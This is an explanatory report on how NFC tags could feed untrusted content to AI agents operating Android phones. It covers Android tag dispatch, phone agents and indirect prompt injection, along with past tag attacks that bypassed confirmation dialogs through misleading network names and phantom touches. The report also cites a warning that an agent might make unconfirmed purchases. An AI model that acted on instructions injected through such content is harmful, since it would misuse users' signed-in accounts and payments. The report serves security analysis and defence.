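# NFC tags as a source of untrusted instructions for AI agents that operate Android phones

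## What are NFC tags, Android intents and phone-operating AI agents?

Near-field communication (NFC) is a short-range radio technology that lets a phone exchange small amounts of data with a card, a payment terminal or a cheap chip held close to it. Such a chip, called an NFC tag, often holds a web address. Android is designed to open a suitable app when the phone reads a tag, without asking the user to choose one. AI agents that operate phones are much newer, and reached ordinary handsets during 2026. They use a language model to interpret the screen, then tap, type and scroll on the user's behalf. Security researchers have studied hostile tags for well over a decade, and others have studied hostile text that AI systems read while working. Both subjects are relevant to a phone whose agent might read something that a tag supplied.

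### Tags and what they hold

*Steal Your Life Using 5 Cents* (Bermejo and Hui, 2017) describes NFC tags as passive data stores that a phone can read or write, and puts the reading distance at under 4 cm. A tag has no battery, so the phone's radio field powers it during reading. NFC is used in public transport, hotel and office door cards, and supermarket product labels. A payment card uses a protected exchange with its terminal, but a phone can simply read the contents of a tag on a poster. A tag at a bus stop might open the timetable, and one on a package might open the maker's instructions.

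The phone can read what such a tag holds but can't identify who put it there. Bermejo and Hui found no mechanism for authenticating the tag when it is read, which allows tag replacement, where someone overwrites a legitimate tag, covers it or swaps it for another.

Most NFC tags store their data in a standard format called NDEF (NFC Data Exchange Format). According to Google's *NFC basics*, an NDEF message consists of one or more records, each with a field for the data's type and a payload containing the data. The payload may be plain text, a media file or a URI, and the standard also has a "smart poster" type.

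A URI (uniform resource identifier), such as a web address, is a string that identifies a resource. The part before the colon gives the kind of resource, such as "https" for a web page, "tel" for a phone number to dial, or "mailto" for an email address. A URI only names a resource, and the software that receives it determines what happens next.

### How Android apps start one another

Android keeps apps separate, so they have to communicate through the operating system, using intents. Google defines an intent as a "messaging object you can use to request an action". An intent can open a screen of an app (an "activity"), start a background service or broadcast an announcement.

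An explicit intent specifies the exact component that should respond. An implicit intent specifies an action and lets Android find an app that can perform it. For example, when a user taps a web address in a chat, the chat app sends an intent with the action "view" and the address in a separate data field. Android compares the intent with the filters that installed apps have declared, which describe the requests each app accepts. If one app matches, it opens immediately. If several match, the user picks one from a list, unless they have already set a default.

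Android handles a scanned tag through a process called tag dispatch, which turns the tag's contents into an intent and chooses the app that receives it. The matching rules select an app that can handle the request, without checking whether the address is trustworthy.

When an intent starts an activity, the user sees a screen appear. This offers modest protection, but only if a person is looking at the screen. Google warns developers against using implicit intents for background services partly because the user can't see which service starts.

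### What a phone agent does

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating the phone. It works in a loop, reading the phone's state and then acting on it by tapping, typing or opening apps. One of Google's example requests is to reorder last week's groceries.

The agent's software captures a screenshot, a structured description of the screen, or both, and sends this to a language model with the user's request and usually some record of earlier steps. The model reasons about the next step and returns an action, such as a tap on the order history, which the software performs. The software then captures the new screen, and the loop repeats until the order is ready or the agent needs the user.

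The structured description is usually Android's accessibility tree, which exists for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists buttons, text fields and labels with their positions and properties. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) write in *Not an A11y* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility") that agent frameworks favour the tree because it is more efficient and reliable than screenshots alone. The tree can contain text that never appears on the screen, so a person watching the screen may not see everything the agent reads.

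Each pass through the loop brings in new content, much of it from neither the user nor the agent's developer. Shops write product descriptions, strangers write reviews, and anyone with the user's contact details can send a message that appears as a notification. The model chooses its next action with all of this content in its input.

### Phone agents in late 2026

Google's assistant, Gemini, is the most prominent example outside China. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes three ways for an assistant like Gemini to work with an app. The assistant can use functions that the app offers on the phone, connect to a remote server that the app's developer runs, or control the app's interface directly. Developers must build the functions and the server, but direct control requires no change to the app. Gemini is a phone agent because it can control apps in this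 third way.

The Android framework behind it is Computer Control, which only assistants preloaded by the phone's manufacturer can use. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display, where the assistant captures the screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing. It can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a transaction. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* adds that Gemini cannot access the rest of the device from this virtual window, and that what happens there is processed in the cloud.

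The feature started in March 2026 with six ride-hailing and food apps, and Google announced support for more than 40 in July. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that the list Google's servers send to phones on the stable version of Android 17 had 114 entries by 12 November. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so an imitation of a listed app does not qualify. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list, but Gemini could not yet operate them directly, so the count overstates how many apps work.

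In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) describes trying the feature in late November, after Google extended it to Pixel 10 phones in India, Japan and the UK. Gemini compared Uber fares, filled a grocery basket and repeated an old coffee order, with some back-and-forth. It asked for permission in each app and left the final payment to the user. But on its help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google warns that Gemini might make mistakes, including buying something without the user's permission, and calls monitoring the most important protection.

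In China, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on 14 September 2026. The assistant comes on the NaviX Ultra, a phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reported that it could carry out tasks across several apps by simulating taps, a function still in beta. By mid-October, the makers of 151 apps, including the payment app Alipay, had rejected the assistant, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). ByteDance said the assistant would not operate apps whose makers had declined.

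Other Chinese manufacturers are also building agents into their operating systems. *Chinese phone makers integrate agentic AI into new models* (China Economic Review, 2026) described new systems from Oppo, Vivo and Honor that give agents access to apps, personal data and device functions. Agents can use such access without tapping through screens. Xiaomi's miClaw, for instance, runs with high privileges and can call more than 50 system tools, according to *从聊天到办事* (杨, 2026), a Chinese comparison of manufacturers' assistants. Honor's YOYO uses a software interface where an app offers one and simulated screen operation where it doesn't. But in mid-September Honor was still waiting for regulators to approve the screen-operating function, according to *一句话调动十几个App，手机厂商抢夺AI时代的“调度权”* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

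Anyone who would rather build an agent can start from an open framework. MobileRun, described in Mobilerun's *A framework for controlling mobile devices through LLM agents*, connects a choice of language models to tools that inspect a phone's interface, tap, swipe and type. Minitap's *mobile-use* does a similar job with several cooperating components for tasks such as planning, perception and execution. Both rely mainly on the accessibility tree and supplement it with screenshots. MobileRun can also run without screenshots, and it lets the developer choose between a direct mode and one with a separate planning step. More suitable models are also becoming available. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* that Google built the ability to see a screen and act on it into a general-purpose model for developers in June 2026.

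An agent that watches the phone's ordinary screen would probably see a page that a tag had just opened there, but Gemini might never see it because it is confined to a virtual display with approved apps. These are inferences from how the systems work, and Google's description of Computer Control does not mention NFC.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection uses text to make an AI system depart from the instructions it is supposed to follow. In the direct form, the attacker types that text to the system as its user, for example to get around the developer's rules. In the indirect form, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the system reads while serving someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains instructions addressed to the AI. The user may not know the instructions are there.

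Google warns Gemini users on its help page that websites, in-app content, emails, documents and multimedia can carry untrusted instructions, which could lead to a changed delivery address or an unconfirmed order. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested nine carriers on phone agents, including notifications, calendar entries and contact notes, but not NFC tags. Their attacks succeeded often enough to show that the danger is real.

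The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read from the screen as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers label these parts and train models to give more weight to the user than to a web page. But the labels are part of the input too, and training makes a model likely to follow that priority but doesn't enforce it. A language model has no strict separation between instructions and data like the one in an Android intent, which puts the action in one field and the data in another, and Android does not treat a sentence in the data field as a new action.

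An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a screen, because it must follow some to do its job, such as entering a postcode in a form or choosing a size before checkout. It has to work out which instructions serve the user's request. Provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from, would help, and Deivasigamani and colleagues list awareness of it among their security goals for phone agents. But that origin is easy to lose once text from many places sits side by side in a model's input.

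In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone without authority leads into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission named a billing file in the directory as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

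A phone agent is a deputy that can do far more than a compiler. It may work in apps where the user is signed in and has saved addresses and payment methods. An attacker who can't open those apps might still be able to put text where the agent will read it.

### From opening a page to directing an agent

A tag can already choose what a phone opens. Can it also choose what an agent does?

When Android receives a URI from an NFC tag, it finds an app and starts a screen. The consequences can be serious, but the tag's contents have no further effect unless the user or the app takes further action. An agent could continue by itself through several screens and perhaps several apps. For a tag to steer the agent, the agent would have to observe the tag's contents, or the page or app they open. The model would then have to treat that material as an instruction rather than as information. The agent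 would also need enough authority to finish what the attacker wanted, with no confirmation step to stop it.

There appears to be no published experiment in which a phone agent encounters a malicious tag. Any assessment of the risk therefore has to infer a connection between research on how an attacker's content reaches the phone through tags and research on how agents respond to prompt injection once they have read hostile content.

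## What does Android do when a phone reads a tag?

When a phone reads an NFC tag, Android works out what kind of data the tag holds, builds an intent and finds an app to receive it. For example, if a museum puts a tag behind the poster at its entrance with a link to its opening hours, a visitor can open the page by holding a phone against the poster. Usually the visitor doesn't have to confirm anything, though this varies with the version of Android, the phone's maker and, by some users' accounts, the mobile network.

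### From the radio to an intent

An Android phone normally looks for tags whenever NFC is on and the screen is unlocked, without the user opening an app or pressing a button. aospbooks' *NFC*, a third-party guide that quotes Android's source code, says that full polling requires an unlocked screen and that a limited form runs on the lock screen for payments. Manufacturers decide whether a new phone comes with NFC switched on, and the user can switch it off. An agent that works on the phone's ordinary screen presumably needs it unlocked, so with NFC on, the phone would probably be looking for tags the whole time the agent was working.

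When the phone detects a tag, Android's NFC service reads the NDEF message and passes it to the tag dispatcher. Android uses the first record to decide how to interpret the whole message. According to Google, a three-bit field in that record determines how Android should read the record's type field. Android tries to derive either a URI or a MIME type from these two fields and, for some types, from the payload. A MIME type is a standard label for a kind of data, such as "text/plain" for plain text.

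| First record on the tag | What Android derives | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| URI | A URI | The payload |
| Smart poster | A URI | The URI record inside the payload |
| Absolute URI, a less efficient format | A URI | The type field |
| External type, which an organisation defines for itself | A URI in a special Android scheme | The organisation's domain and its name for the type |
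| Text | The MIME type "text/plain" | The record's type |
| Media | A MIME type | The type field |
| Empty, unknown or connection handover | Neither | Android falls back on the tag's radio technology |

A smart poster contains its own NDEF message, with a URI and optional extras such as a title and an icon. Android unwraps this message and dispatches the tag by the URI, so the title doesn't affect which app opens.

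Android then puts the URI or MIME type into an intent, along with the tag's identifier and the complete NDEF message. The first record therefore determines where the intent goes, but the receiving app can read all the others. The museum's tag is the simplest case, with a single URI record whose payload is a web address.

### Which app receives the intent

Google lists three NFC intents, which the dispatcher tries in order of priority:

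1. ACTION_NDEF_DISCOVERED carries the URI or MIME type from the first record. An app can register for a narrow range of these, such as the addresses on one website.
2. ACTION_TECH_DISCOVERED goes by the tag's radio technology instead of its contents. An app that reads one kind of access card, for example, can register for the technologies in that card.
3. ACTION_TAG_DISCOVERED matches any tag. Google has deprecated it from Android 17 onwards.

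If no app has registered for the first intent, the dispatcher tries the second, and then the third. If no app has registered for any of the three, Android does nothing. The dispatcher starts with the second intent if the first record yields neither a URI nor a MIME type, or if the tag uses a known technology but holds no NDEF data.

Two mechanisms can override this order. An app that is on the screen can use foreground dispatch to receive tags ahead of every other app. A tag can also specify an app with an Android application record, which holds the app's package name, the identifier that Android uses for it. Android searches the entire message for this record and starts the specified app even if the normal matching leads to a different app, several apps or none. If the app isn't installed, Android opens Google Play so that the user can download it. Foreground dispatch still takes priority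 over an Android application record.

According to the NFC Forum's *Cross-platform NFC Tag UX* (2022), a developer guide from the industry body behind NDEF, Android opens web and email addresses from a tag directly in the browser or email app. For a phone number or text-message link, Android first opens a screen headed "New tag collected" that lists the possible actions, so a tag with a phone number on it doesn't start a call by itself. The guide describes Android 11, and manufacturers may have changed these screens since.

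### Why Android avoids asking, and where it asks anyway

Google advises developers to register only for the tags their app needs, so that the list of matching apps seldom appears at all.

Its reason is that a phone reads a tag only at very short range, so a user who has to study the screen and tap it will probably move the phone away and break the connection. A comment in the copy of Android's source code that e Foundation hosts for its own Android variant also says the list of apps can "disrupt the interaction with the tag".

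This is a good reason when an app still has to exchange data with the tag, for instance to write to it. It is much weaker for the museum's link, because Android has already read the address by the time it builds the intent and no longer needs the tag. Asking the visitor a question at that point would take one tap and lose no data.

Android's developers have written a dialog that asks the user before opening a link received through NFC. The Android Open Source Project's *Snap for 4407597*, a code change for Android 8.1, adds the dialog, which is titled "Open link?". It includes a message that the phone received a link through NFC, the full address, and buttons to open the link or cancel. But the same change includes a setting that controls the dialog and is off by default. When the setting is off, the code starts the matching app immediately. The setting is still off in a later copy of the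 project's settings file.

Some phones show a prompt before they open a link from a tag. In the forum thread *Open NFC URL without confirmation (Android 11)*, the owner of a Pixel 3 has to confirm each link. The owner is a customer of the US network Verizon, and another user suspects that inserting a Verizon SIM card turns the prompt on. In a second thread, *Why does one NFC tag require me to enter a URL*, someone's Android phone shows an "Open link" button for one tag but not for another, although the owner had configured both with the same app. LG's *NFC*, a page from a phone manual, describes an optional alert for contacts and URLs received by NFC.

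These isolated reports don't show how many phones show a confirmation prompt. The source code is better evidence of the standard behaviour, which is to open a web link without confirmation unless several apps can open it. The only way to know whether a particular phone adds a prompt is to test it.

On an iPhone, by contrast, touching a tag only brings up a notification, and nothing opens until the user taps it, according to the NFC Forum. The tap is required even if only one app could handle the link. An iPhone can also read a tag while showing the lock screen, where the notification then appears. If the link uses an app's private scheme instead of a web address, iOS asks for a further confirmation the first time.

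iOS also acts on fewer kinds of tag. Its background reading looks for URI records and ignores a contact card, for example, which Android would pass to an app. Android can also join a Wi-Fi network or connect to a Bluetooth device after the user touches a suitable tag.

Android usually treats bringing the phone to a tag as a request to open it. aospbooks describes closeness as a natural form of authentication because the user has to tap deliberately, but that seems too generous for tags. Holding a phone to a poster shows at most that the user wanted whatever the poster advertised, and the user can't read the address before Android acts on it. People also bring phones close to NFC chips without meaning to, as Google found when apps kept opening on phones near credit cards.

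### What changed in Android 16

Before Android 16, web links on tags went through the NFC intents, like all other tag content. Google says that scanning a tag with a web link now triggers ACTION_VIEW instead of ACTION_NDEF_DISCOVERED. ACTION_VIEW is a general intent that a chat app also sends when the user taps a web address in a message.

Developers who want their app to open their website's links from a tag should now use Android App Links. The developer places a file on the website listing the apps allowed to open its links. Android checks the file and can then open the app directly, without offering the browser as an alternative. An app registered only for the NFC intent no longer matches a web link.

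A complaint on the forum of GrapheneOS, a security-focused variant of Android, fits this account. In *android 16 yubikey via nfc not starting yubico authenticator*, PeterPan writes that touching a YubiKey, a security key that a phone can read by NFC, to the phone used to open the maker's authenticator app. After the upgrade to Android 16, a pop-up showed a web link instead. The new intent would explain why the app stopped opening, but not why the pop-up appeared.

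aospbooks gives a slightly different order, in which the dispatcher tries ACTION_NDEF_DISCOVERED first and turns to ACTION_VIEW for web addresses only if that fails. Under that order an app with only an NFC registration would still open. Google's account is the more authoritative and agrees better with PeterPan's experience, but the two may describe different builds of the software.

The change also makes it harder for an app to tell where a link came from. Google tells developers to confirm that a tag was the source by checking that the intent is one of the NFC intents. That check no longer works for web links, because they now arrive as "view" intents, which any app can send. The code that aospbooks quotes attaches the tag's details when it creates the intent, before it sets the action, which suggests that an app that looked for those details might still find them. An app that simply opens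 the address would have no reason to look, so an agent reading the resulting page might not be able to tell that the link came from a tag.

Android 16 also made the NFC software easier to replace. The Android Open Source Project's *NFC Services* describes it as an optional module that Google can update separately from the rest of the system. Two phones running the same version of Android may therefore handle tags differently, and a phone's behaviour may change without an Android upgrade.

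Something like this may have happened to Reda (2025), who tested tags with two Samsung phones on Android 16 and described the results in a discussion of Web NFC, a technology that lets web pages read tags. Both phones had been showing a "New Tag Scanned" pop-up, then stopped, seemingly overnight. The cause could be an update to the NFC software or a change in Samsung's own software.

### What changed in Android 17

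An app that targets Android 17, meaning it is built to that version's rules, must require a permission named DISPATCH_NFC_MESSAGE on the screen that receives NFC intents. Google says this ensures that only the NFC system service can send such intents to that screen. Bayton's catalogue of Android's system apps lists the permission among those the NFC app holds and classes it as "signature or privileged", which means an ordinary app from a store can't obtain it.

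The rule protects apps against forged intents, which another app on the phone could otherwise send to imitate the result of a tag scan. The receiving app can rely on the NFC service having sent the intent, but the rule doesn't establish who wrote the tag. An older app that doesn't target Android 17 can still receive NFC intents without this protection.

The requirement probably doesn't affect web links, because Google ties it to NFC intents and web links now arrive as "view" intents. A browser could hardly require the permission for view intents, since chat and email apps also need to send it links.

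Android 17 also stops sending NFC intents to apps in a stopped state, which are apps the user has never opened, or has forced to stop and not opened since. Reading a tag can therefore no longer start a never-opened app through an NFC intent.

Android 17 is still the current stable version. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported the first test release of Android 18 on 4 December 2026, in *Android 18 Beta 1 makes a surprise early debut for Pixel phones*. Android 18's new NFC safeguards concern payments, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android 18 beta adds safeguards against contactless payment fraud*.

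### The "Launch via NFC" list

Android also keeps a list of apps that may start when the phone reads a tag. According to Google, the list is under Settings > Apps > Special app access > Launch via NFC. Every app is allowed until the user excludes it.

Chang's *Add NFC TagIntentAppPreference System API* contains the code behind the list. When Android first sends an app a tag intent, it adds the app to the list and marks it as allowed. If the user later disallows the app, Android withholds all three NFC intents from it. George's *Adding Nfc Tag App Preference setting to special_access settings* adds the matching settings screen, whose original text describes permission for an app to "launch and get tag contents".

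Since Android 16, the user also gets a notification when an app receives its first NFC intent, with an option to disallow the app. By then the app has already received the first tag's contents, so disallowing it only prevents later launches.

Google added the list of allowed apps because users had complained that some apps repeatedly came to the front of the screen when the phone lay near a credit card, a watch or another phone. Allowing apps by default makes sense for that purpose, since the user notices the annoying app and turns it off. But the list offers no way to judge a tag or an address, so an allowed app can receive suitable data from any tag.

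It is also uncertain whether the list governs web links, because Chang's rule names the three NFC intents and Android 16 removed web links from that group. Even if the list covers the browser, disallowing the browser would presumably block every web link on a tag, including the museum's.

Not every phone seems to have the list. The code checks whether the device supports it. Reda looked for the menu in December 2025 and found only a "Special access" page that didn't mention NFC.

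### The museum's poster on three versions of Android

On Android 15, the dispatcher reads the museum's web address from the tag and puts it into an ACTION_NDEF_DISCOVERED intent. If the visitor's phone has one browser and no museum app, the browser opens the page with the opening hours. A museum app that has registered for the site's addresses could open instead. The visitor might have to choose between the app and the browser, unless the museum has used App Links to make its app the default.

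On Android 16, the same tag produces a "view" intent. A visitor without the museum's app would usually notice no difference, because the browser still opens the page. But if the app is installed and has registered only for NFC intents, the page now opens in the browser instead of the app. If the museum uses App Links, its app opens directly.

On Android 17, the link should take the same route as on Android 16. The new rules would matter if the museum also had a tag beside a painting, with data in the museum's own format to start an audio guide in its app. If that app targeted Android 17, its developer would have to protect the receiving screen with the new permission. A visitor who had just downloaded the app would have to open it once before Android would send it the tag's data. On a phone with the "Launch via NFC" list, the first successful scan would also bring up the notification.

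A visitor with an iPhone at the entrance would have to tap a notification before the page opened. On a standard Android phone running any of these versions, with one browser and no competing app, the page opens without that step. If someone had replaced the museum's tag with one holding a different web address, the Android phone would open that address in the same way.

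## What have malicious tags been shown to do to Android phones?

Researchers have shown that malicious tags could do more to some phones than open the wrong page. In 2012 a researcher used a tag to run code directly on a phone, and in 2026 a Russian security company found that a tag could install an app on Google's Pixel phones. Both attacks relied on bugs that later updates fixed. Some other flaws in Android's NFC software seem to require a malicious app already on the phone, in which case a tag alone would not be enough.

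### Three meanings of "spoofing"

Researchers use "spoofing" for three deceptions that work quite differently.

A tag can hold a URI that doesn't match its surroundings. For example, a flyer for a bank's prize draw might carry a tag that leads to an imitation of the bank's website. Whoever made the flyer also wrote the tag, so nobody has tampered with it. Bermejo and Hui, citing earlier work by Collin Mulliner and colleagues, describe how an attacker copies a trusted website and puts it at an almost identical address, so that an incautious user won't notice the difference. The same approach works with phone numbers and text messages. The user judges the flyer by how it looks, but Android can't check the tag against the flyer because the phone receives only the tag's data.

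An attacker who replaces a legitimate tag exploits people's trust in whoever provided it, such as a museum whose visitors touch its tags. The museum can prevent overwriting by making its tag read-only, but Maruyama, Wakabayashi and Mori point out in *Trojan of Things* (2017) that an attacker can still swap the tag for another. Bermejo and Hui add the case of an attacker who places a device between a phone and a payment terminal, where the user expects the phone to react.

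An app installed on the phone can also deceive the user. It can intercept the contents of a genuine tag and change them before the user sees them, or make it appear that the phone has read a tag when there was none.

Scanning the tag with a second phone is one way to tell these cases apart. If an app has altered the contents, only an uninfected phone would reveal the change, according to *NFC False Tag Vulnerability*, a report on this kind of attack by the security company Checkmarx. If the tag itself is malicious, both phones will receive the same address.

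### Opening an attacker's page

Charlie Miller, a security researcher, demonstrated several NFC attacks at the Black Hat conference in 2012. According to Android Central's *Android NFC 'hacking' is ingenious, but not yet dangerous*, Miller used a Nexus S with Android 2.3, a Galaxy Nexus with Android 4.0 and a Nokia N9. Many of the most alarming attacks were on the Nokia, which ran MeeGo, not Android, so those attacks are not evidence about Android.

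Miller showed that a tag could make the Galaxy Nexus browser open a malicious page without a prompt. The phone did this as part of Android Beam, a feature for passing data between phones that Google has since dropped. Android Central considered this a valid security concern but not an exploit in the traditional sense, since an attacker would still need a flaw in the browser to do anything further. The phone also had to be switched on, with NFC enabled, and almost touching the tag, and the user had to miss the tone or vibration that accompanies a scan.

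Five years later, Bermejo and Hui studied automatic opening on newer phones and reported that an unlocked phone with NFC on opens a tag's link without any action by the user. They used a OnePlus 3T with Android 7.1.1, a Samsung C7 with Android 6.0.1, and a Xiaomi Mi3W with both Android 5.1 and 6.0.1. They list three browsers for each of these four set-ups, always including Chrome and Firefox.

However, they don't give results for individual phones or browsers, so the list of devices they tried doesn't show how often an attack worked. They also warn that an attack may or may not work on a given combination of hardware and software.

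Automatic opening is still the best-supported finding in this research. Miller demonstrated it, Bermejo and Hui reported it on later versions of Android, and Maruyama and colleagues list it among the actions Android takes without prompting the user. This behavior also matches the default setting in Android's source code.

### What the page could do next

Once the page is open, the attacker can do whatever a website can do to a visitor. Bermejo and Hui built a test page that fingerprinted the phone by collecting enough details of the browser and device to recognise them again. Any website can attempt this, but an attacker using tags also knows where each tag is, and can give each one a slightly different web address to show which one the phone has read.

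This gets around the usual protection for location data. A browser asks for the user's permission before it gives a website the phone's position, but here the website doesn't need to request the position from the phone. Bermejo and Hui suggest that tags near the card readers in a transport network could reveal a commuter's route and working hours. This is among their most convincing proposals, because it requires neither a software bug nor a mistake by the user after the phone reads the tag.

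They also argue that a link could misuse accounts the user is already signed in to, for instance to like a Facebook page, follow someone on Twitter or transfer money from a bank account. The evidence for this is much weaker. Their Facebook example is a request that includes the user's access token, a secret that a stranger's tag wouldn't contain. They concede that following someone on Twitter may require the user to take part. The bank in their third example is imaginary, and the transfer would work only if a real bank accepted a link as sufficient authorization.

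This last attack is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a website accepts a request because it comes from a signed-in browser, without checking that the user meant to make it. The weakness is in the website, so a link in an email could exploit it just as well as a link on a tag.

Bermejo and Hui mention other possible attacks, such as accessing the camera and microphone if the user has already allowed it in the browser, or accessing the phone's files through known browser flaws if the phone lacks the latest updates. They don't report testing these. They also state that a contact card on a tag can add a malicious contact without the user's permission, and they print an example card, but they don't say which of their phones saved it.

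Miller's demonstration is better evidence that a page opened by a tag can compromise a phone. The built-in browser in Android 4.0.1 had a bug that let a specially designed page run code on the device. Android Central pointed out that this version had appeared only on the Galaxy Nexus, which by the time of the conference had already received an update to Android 4.0.4 or 4.1.1, depending on the carrier.

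### Tags hidden in ordinary objects

Android Central also dismissed Miller's attacks, arguing that anything requiring physical access to a phone is of little use to criminals and that someone with access to an unlocked phone would have better options than NFC. This is reasonable if the attacker is holding the victim's phone, but less persuasive for a tag, which an attacker can leave somewhere and never visit again.

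Maruyama and colleagues at Waseda University in Japan hid tags in objects that nobody would think of scanning, and waited for phones to come close by accident. Earlier attacks mostly relied on people choosing to hold a phone against a visible target, such as a poster.

In one experiment, researchers embedded a tag in a toy one-dollar bill and put the bill in a wallet. An unlocked phone placed in the same pocket as the wallet read the tag. An unlocked phone also read a tag behind a trouser pocket. The researchers also installed equipment under the top of a desk, including a device that could imitate different tags in turn. They used 24 smartphones in their reading experiments.

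The choice of object affects who the victims are. A banknote passes from person to person, so one tag could reach many phones, and the attacker would be hard to trace. Clothing is better suited to an attack on a particular person. A library desk stays in place, so its tag could reach the phone of anyone who sits there. Maruyama and colleagues quote advice from Wall of Sheep, a security awareness group, not to trust third-party tags, but people can't follow that advice if they don't know a tag is present.

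All three examples require the phone to be unlocked and awake. Most people's phones are locked after a minute or two in a pocket, so the banknote and trousers examples are better evidence that the radio works through a wallet and cloth than that the attack is practical. The desk example is more realistic because people often put a phone down while they are still using it.

A phone agent working on the ordinary screen could meet this condition while the owner does something else, perhaps with the phone lying on a table. The owner would then be less likely to notice a new page opening. This is an inference from the conditions of the Waseda experiments, which did not involve an agent.

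### Getting past Android's questions

As of 2017, according to Maruyama and colleagues, a tag could open a web address on an Android phone, start a specified app or send an intent to an app that handles NFC, all without the user's approval. It could also start an Instant App, a type of app that ran without installation. The user had to approve sending an email, joining a Wi-Fi network or pairing with a Bluetooth device.

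The actions that needed approval were also the more dangerous ones. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi network can place themselves between the phone and the websites it contacts. An attacker whose Bluetooth mouse is paired with the phone can control it remotely. Maruyama and colleagues therefore developed two ways to get past the approval step.

One attack used Android's own dialog to mislead the user. When a tag offered a Wi-Fi network, Android asked whether to connect and included the network's name in the question. The attacker chooses that name, which can be up to 32 bytes long. Maruyama and colleagues showed that a suitable name could make the question appear to be about restoring a lost connection.

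This trick depends on the exact wording of the question, which varies with the phone's language and manufacturer. The Waseda team examined 24 Android phones and found that several manufacturers had written their own wording. The equipment in the desk could adapt by first sending the phone to a web page that identified its model and language, then imitating a second tag with matching text.

The other technique produced touches without a finger. A touchscreen detects a finger by the small electrical change it causes, and a strong electric field at the right frequency can cause a similar change. Hobbyists had already noticed false touches when they held phones near plasma balls. Touchscreen manufacturers had added protection against interference from chargers and displays, but that interference is much weaker than a deliberate field. Maruyama and colleagues built a device to produce such fields,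 the Phantom touch generator, and tried it on seven smartphones.

A tag only brings up the confirmation request, and the generator is used to try to press the button that accepts it. The generator needs high-voltage equipment and a power supply, which would fit under a desk but not in a banknote. Both the generator and the misleading network name undermine the assumption that a tap on a confirmation button reflects what the owner wants. The owner may tap without understanding the request because the network name is misleading, or the generator may press the button without the owner touching it.

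### Tags that exploited bugs

Miller also showed that a malicious tag could make a Nexus S running Android 2.3 execute code without opening a web page. The attack exploited bugs in how Android 2.3 managed memory and could give an attacker complete control of the phone. It had the most serious consequences of the Android attacks Miller showed, but it affected few phones. Although Android 2.3 was still the most widely used version, most phones with NFC ran a newer one. The Nexus S itself had received an update to Android 4.1, and Android Central could not think of any phone with both NFC and Android 2.3 that lacked an update to at least Android 4.0.3.

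A much more recent bug, catalogued as CVE-2026-57012, affected Google's Pixel phones. In the Russian news report *Без кликов и разрешений*, Antipov (2026) wrote that a specially prepared NFC tag could make a Pixel download, install and launch an app without the owner's confirmation. Alyona Sklyarova of the Russian security company Positive Technologies discovered the flaw, which was rated high severity. Google fixed it in the September 2026 security updates.

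Normally, a tag can only open Google Play for an app that isn't installed, and the user decides whether to download it. On a vulnerable Pixel, a tag could apparently install the app without the user's approval and then start it.

But the attack worked only "under certain conditions", and Antipov doesn't say what they were, so it is impossible to judge how many Pixels were at risk or whether an attacker could have used the flaw with a tag in a public place. A headline in *Sanctioned Russian firm identifies multiple security vulnerabilities in Android and Apple devices* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a flaw that "compromised a device just through a malicious NFC tag". The headline leaves out the conditions and makes the attack sound easier than the Russian report does.

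Positive Technologies is under sanctions, according to the headline, so readers could reasonably be cautious about the company's own account. But if Google released a fix, as Antipov reports, there was a real flaw, whatever the conditions for exploiting it.

### Flaws that need an app on the phone

In 2019 Checkmarx described a flaw (CVE-2019-9295) in Tags, the app that came with Android and displayed the contents of many kinds of NFC tag. Tags had a screen that any other app could open, and it didn't check whether the data it received had come from the NFC system, so a malicious app could pass it fake tag data.

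A malicious app could exploit the flaw without any tag nearby, by making Tags show a pop-up as if the phone had just read one. An unexpected pop-up would probably make the user suspicious, so Checkmarx also built a version that waited until the user scanned a real tag and was expecting a result. It then changed the data read from the tag and passed it to Tags for display. In the test, the tag held one phone number and the screen showed another.

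The malicious app needed no special permission, because it only registered to receive tag data and never used the NFC hardware. But it had to be installed on the phone, and the user had to tap the false number or link before anything happened. Web links were harder to intercept than phone numbers. On a Samsung S8, Chrome had registered for web links too, so Android prompted the user to choose an app. The attack then succeeded only if the user picked the malicious app, which might imitate Chrome to make this more likely.

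Google rated the flaw as moderate and fixed it in Android 10 but not in earlier versions, so phones that never received Android 10 remained vulnerable. Later changes to Android should make this type of attack harder. Since Android 16, web links no longer go through the NFC intents, and Android 17 lets newer apps refuse NFC intents that don't come from the system. But an app may still register for other kinds of tag data and could presumably show the user something different on its own screen.

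Three flaws that Google disclosed in June 2026 seem to belong to the same group. NVD's *CVE-2026-0081 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a missing permission check that lets an attacker "spoof an NFC event". This could allow "local escalation of privilege", meaning that someone who already has limited access to the phone gains more than they should have. The attacker would not need the user to do anything.

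The description most naturally means that an app already on the phone could fake an NFC event. It doesn't mention a tag or indicate that a stranger's tag would be enough to do this.

Google's severity score makes this reading less certain. Google gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its score treats the flaw as one that an attacker can exploit over a network with no existing privileges, which doesn't fit the word "local" in Google's own description. Intruder, a security company that republishes the database's entries, lists a separate score of 7.8 under an older version of CVSS. That score assumes local access and low privileges, such as those of an ordinary app. CVSS also has a category for attacks from nearby, including over short-range radio, but neither score uses it.

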